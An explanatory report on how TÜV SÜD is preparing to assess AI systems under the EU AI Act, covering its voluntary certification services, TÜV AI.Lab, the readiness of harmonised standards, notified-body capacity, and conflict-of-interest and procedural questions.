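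A news search on 6 December 2026 found no report that any TÜV SÜD company had applied for or received designation under the AI Act. One may still have applied, since an application could remain confidential. A completed designation can be confirmed in NANDO, where it should appear.

*Notified Body*, a page on a compliance website, lists "TÜV Süd AI Conformity" as a notified body as of April 2026, but this is not good evidence that TÜV SÜD has been through the designation procedure. Neither of the TÜV SÜD companies that hold the relevant product designations has that name, and in April the KI-MIG had not yet given any German authority the task of designating AI assessors. The page also places medical devices and machinery in Annex II of the AI Act, where the Commission's 2021 proposal had them, instead of Annex I.

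## What has TÜV SÜD built while standards and assessors are scarce?

TÜV SÜD can offer voluntary AI tests without being designated as a notified body, and it has been selling them while it waits for the authorities and the standards committees. It has also helped set up a joint laboratory for test methods. None of this work counts as a conformity assessment under the AI Act, but it gives assessors practice and attracts manufacturers who may need a notified body later.

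### TÜV AI.Lab and the voluntary services

In October 2023 TÜV SÜD founded TÜV AI.Lab together with TÜV Rheinland, TÜV NORD, TÜV Hessen and TÜV Thüringen. According to TÜV SÜD, the joint venture develops measurable conformity criteria and methods for testing them, and supports the writing of standards. For example, the Act requires the lung tumour software to be accurate and robust, but sets no figures. Somebody has to decide which scans to test it on, how to distort them, and how many more tumours it may miss on the distorted scans. By using one set of criteria, the five companies can share the cost of working this out and give manufacturers little reason to look for the most lenient of them.

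In 2020, TÜV SÜD developed an AI quality framework that combines legal requirements from around the world with quality criteria. The company also certifies organisations under ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, and under IEEE CertifAIEd, a programme that evaluates the ethics of AI systems.

TÜV AI.Lab also developed the AI Act Risk Navigator, a free online tool that TÜV SÜD presented in 2025. A company answers multiple-choice questions about its AI system, with references to the legal text, and the tool shows the likely risk class and obligations. TÜV SÜD says the tool does not replace a legal evaluation. The omnibus has since changed the classification rules, so a company that classified its system in 2025 should classify it again.

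In July 2025 TÜV SÜD (2025) introduced a test mark for low-risk AI, which the Act does not require anyone to test. The first uses are software that reduces the energy wasted by automatic sliding doors, and autonomous vehicles that move goods around warehouses and factories. The tests vary by application and cover factors such as energy efficiency, robustness, data processing and functional safety. Whether a system is low-risk depends on its function. Software that plans a robot's route through a factory would qualify, but software that stops the same robot when a person steps in front of it would not, because it has a safety function. The announcement also refers to voluntary commitments under Article 69 of the Act, which was their number in the Commission's 2021 draft. They are now in Article 95.

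The service closest to a notified body's work is the Attestation of Conformity, which TÜV SÜD launched in November 2025. TÜV SÜD examines the product against the Act's general technical requirements and reviews what the manufacturer needs for its technical documentation under Article 11. The customer receives a voluntary certificate and learns how far the system is from legal compliance. The certificate may cover "some or all" of the requirements. A hospital that is offered one should ask what TÜV SÜD tested, because two manufacturers can hold the same kind of certificate after very different amounts of testing.

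The attestation does not entitle a manufacturer to use the CE marking. The marking depends on the manufacturer's declaration of conformity and, where the law requires a notified body, on that body's official assessment. A voluntary test replaces neither, even if the same people later repeat the test officially.

From 2027 the TÜV companies will also offer a joint certification programme, which TÜV AI.Lab developed. Hesse (2026), in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, describes three certifications that customers can choose separately:

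- AI Core Check covers basic quality and safety requirements for systems that are not high-risk.
- AI Risk Coverage looks at the risks of a particular use. Assessors check documents and visit the site to see how the provider limits those risks.
- AI Assurance adds tests of selected properties, such as how the system copes with unexpected inputs.

The pilot partners were the software company Phnx Alpha, the Baden-Württemberg police and CoPilot Pflege, and their experience is supposed to shape the final criteria. The programme could also give TÜV SÜD work in areas such as recruitment and education, where providers of high-risk systems assess their own systems but may want an outside opinion.

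TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* cites the association's own study as evidence of demand. The polling institute forsa interviewed 1,009 people for the study, and 73% considered voluntary AI certification by independent bodies important. This shows public support for certification, but not that companies will pay for it.

TÜV SÜD's announcements of these services give no figures for its AI assessors, their training or its investment. Without these figures, it is impossible to estimate how many high-risk systems the company could assess in a year.

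### Which standards are ready?

The AI standards come from JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. In May 2023 the Commission asked for them by April 2025, and in 2025 it moved the deadline to August 2026, according to a presentation from the Council of the EU. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, counts 18 published standards from the committee and 35 in development. The count of 18 overstates progress because it includes technical reports on data governance and environmental sustainability, which give no presumption of conformity, and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists.

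For the AI Act, three standards show how far the work has come ("prEN" marks a draft):

- **EN 18286, quality management.** This is the first finished standard in support of the Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its entry into force as a harmonised standard to 14 October. The Commission announced the citation in the Official Journal on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports.
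- **prEN 18228, risk management.** The committee sent the draft to CEN's members for comment in May 2026, as the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows.
- **prEN 18229-1, logging.** This draft has been at the same stage since 28 May 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date, nine months after the Commission's deadline.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal only after reviewing whether it accurately reflects the Act. The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after it was adopted. If the logging standard is published on time and its citation takes as long, it would be usable from about September 2027, three months before the rules for biometric systems apply and 11 months before those for AI in products.

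To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that AI standards can skip the final formal vote if members approve the draft at the earlier enquiry stage. The committee then addresses members' comments in the next version, which it starts preparing immediately after the standard is published, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Manufacturers and assessors get the standards sooner but may have to learn revised versions soon afterwards.

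A second set of standards will take longer. In the omnibus, the European Parliament and Council want the Commission to request standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of individual product laws. Their drafters are supposed to start from harmonised standards already cited in the Official Journal, so they have little to work from yet for most AI requirements.

### What can an assessor test against?

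Without harmonised standards, TÜV SÜD would have to assess a system directly against the wording of the Act. Suppose the lung software finds 94% of tumours overall but only 86% in women under 50. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and measures against bias, but does not specify how large the gap may be. TÜV SÜD would have to decide whether it is acceptable, considering the clinical evidence, the performance of comparable products and how hospitals will use the software. Another notified body could decide differently from the same figures.

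Assessors can use the draft standards, JTC 21's technical reports, existing standards for medical software and the criteria from TÜV AI.Lab. The lab was also a partner in MISSION KI, a German project to develop a quality standard for AI. According to VDE's *MISSION KI*, the standard comes with an online testing portal. ISO 42001 helps with managing AI but cannot show that a particular product is accurate. None of these documents gives a presumption of conformity under the Act, so a manufacturer that follows them still has to convince the notified body that it meets each requirement.

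An AI system counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity rules if its manufacturer's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act covers the relevant requirements. The lung software cannot use this route because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

TÜV SÜD can now use EN 18286 for quality management. It will still need judgement, because the omnibus allows all small and medium-sized companies to set up a simplified quality management system. An assessor will have to decide, for example, how much of a large manufacturer's full system a start-up with ten employees can leave out.

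### More assessments, and harder ones

Some providers need a notified body only because standards are missing, and EN 18286 does not change this. Self-assessment depends on standards for the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's high-risk chapter, such as data governance, logging and robustness. EN 18286 covers quality management systems, which Section 3 requires. A company that sells face recognition to stadiums would therefore still need a notified body even if it fully followed EN 18286.

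Without standards, each assessment also takes longer, because TÜV SÜD has to develop and justify its own criteria. Demand from these providers would therefore peak early, when each assessment takes the most work.

Medical devices are likely to be TÜV SÜD's main AI business. Most AI medical devices need a notified body with or without standards, so the delay makes the work harder without bringing in many customers. This requirement is probably also why TÜV SÜD can plan for medical AI with more confidence than for biometrics, provided that the MDR reform does not change the rules first.

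### Are there enough notified bodies?

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published count of bodies designated under the AI Act. The number of existing medical device bodies gives an idea of how many might apply, but not of how many have staff who can assess AI.

Team-NB, the European association of medical device notified bodies, warned the Commission in October 2025 that there could be too few notified bodies. According to Taylor (2025) in *Euro Roundup*, the association expected a shortage to jeopardise enforcement, "massively hinder" application of the Act and delay new products. It also feared that unclear rules would lead developers to submit incomplete applications, which need more rounds of review and take up assessors' time. Very detailed qualification requirements would force notified bodies to hire more specialists, raising their costs.

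Team-NB wanted authorities to rely on the existing procedures for appointing notified bodies and to consider compensating them for their higher costs. Its members would benefit from both, so they had a reason to describe the problem in strong terms, but they also had experience of the MDR's slow introduction. The reported warning makes a shortage plausible, but it contains no figures on staff or waiting times to show how large the shortage would be.

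The omnibus has since addressed part of the warning. The deadlines Team-NB was working with are now a year or more later, and the temporary power for existing product bodies is close to what the association had requested. Bodies no longer need an AI designation for machinery. The first wave of applications should also be smaller than the number of AI products in use, because models already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly.

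However, none of these changes adds trained assessors. The temporary power allows a medical device body to check training data, but the body still needs people who can recognise a bad dataset, and they may be the same people who already handle its MDR files. The situation is worse for biometrics, where the rules apply first and the temporary power does not help. Even a small number of customers could overwhelm the few bodies designated by December 2027.

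### Can TÜV SÜD advise companies and then certify them?

TÜV SÜD offers training and gap assessments, in which it compares a company's AI system with the Act's requirements and identifies what is missing. Some of these customers will later need a notified body. Given Article 31's ban on consultancy, the obvious objection is that TÜV SÜD would eventually be checking its own advice. Jacobs and colleagues mention a broader criticism from other scholars, who object that the Act entrusts assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess.

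The usual reply is that finding a fault is different from fixing it. Telling the maker of the lung software that its test data contain too few young women is reporting an assessment result, which a notified body would also have to do, but telling the company which scans to buy and how to retrain the model is helping to develop the product. A general course on the AI Act also creates little conflict, as long as the trainers don't use it to work on a participant's own system.

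This reply is more convincing for the training than for the gap assessments. A customer who has paid for a list of faults will naturally ask how to correct them, and a helpful assessor can start consulting without noticing. TÜV SÜD also has a commercial reason to keep the customer happy, because a certificate leads to years of audits. If TÜV SÜD attests in 2026 that a system meets the requirements, refusing it in 2028 would mean admitting a mistake, unless the product or the standards had changed.

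TÜV SÜD could reduce the problem by using different assessors for the official procedure, limiting gap assessments to findings, and recording all earlier work for the notifying authority. Its announcement of the attestation doesn't state whether the company does any of this. The services seem compatible with Article 31 in principle, but the ZLG would have good reason to ask for these details before designating TÜV SÜD Product Service.

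A related concern is that TÜV AI.Lab helps develop the standards against which its owners will later test, and stricter or more complicated standards could mean more work for them. But the Act calls for notified bodies to take part in standardisation, and committees need people who know how to test products. More openness would help outsiders judge who influenced the result. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make this process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

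### Do procedures from product law suit AI?

Even an independent and competent assessor has to follow the procedure that the law prescribes. Jacobs and colleagues, the DAkkS experts who criticised the Act's reliance on product law for classifying risk, also criticise the procedures in the Section A laws. They compared these procedures with Annex VII, which lawmakers designed for AI, and found that several, including modules B, C, F and G, do not require the notified body to audit the manufacturer's quality management system.

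Examining the design and checking production may be enough for a pressure vessel, but the DAkkS paper argues that it is not enough for AI that keeps learning after sale or whose decisions nobody can fully explain. Such a system may pass its test and get worse later, for example because its outputs influence the data it learns from and make it increasingly biased. An assessor therefore needs to know how the company monitors the system and responds when performance drops, and must return to check whether the company follows its procedures.

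The Commission's omnibus proposal would have solved this problem by adding the audit of the quality management system, but it removed the rules on testing the AI and examining its documentation. The DAkkS paper warned that under module H, which concentrates on quality assurance, a notified body could then approve the organisation without testing its product. The Parliament and Council kept both the audit and the rules on testing and documentation in the final law, which removes most of this objection for Section A products.

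The criticism is weakest for medical devices, because TÜV SÜD already audits their manufacturers' quality management under the MDR. It would be stronger if the MDR reform reduced those audits to one every two years. It still applies to machinery, because two of the procedures TÜV SÜD offers there, modules B and G, include no such audit. Whether the maker of the saw with the hand-detecting camera will be audited depends on how the Commission writes the AI Act's quality management rules into machinery law.

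Better assessors could not close one remaining gap. The MDR requires a notified body to assess custom-made devices only if they are class III implants. Other custom-made devices are exempt, including some in class III, the highest risk class. AI in the exempt devices is therefore not high-risk under the AI Act's product route, as Jacobs and colleagues point out, and the Act's high-risk requirements do not apply to it through the MDR. They give the example of custom-made software that informs treatment decisions and could contribute to a patient's death if it is wrong.
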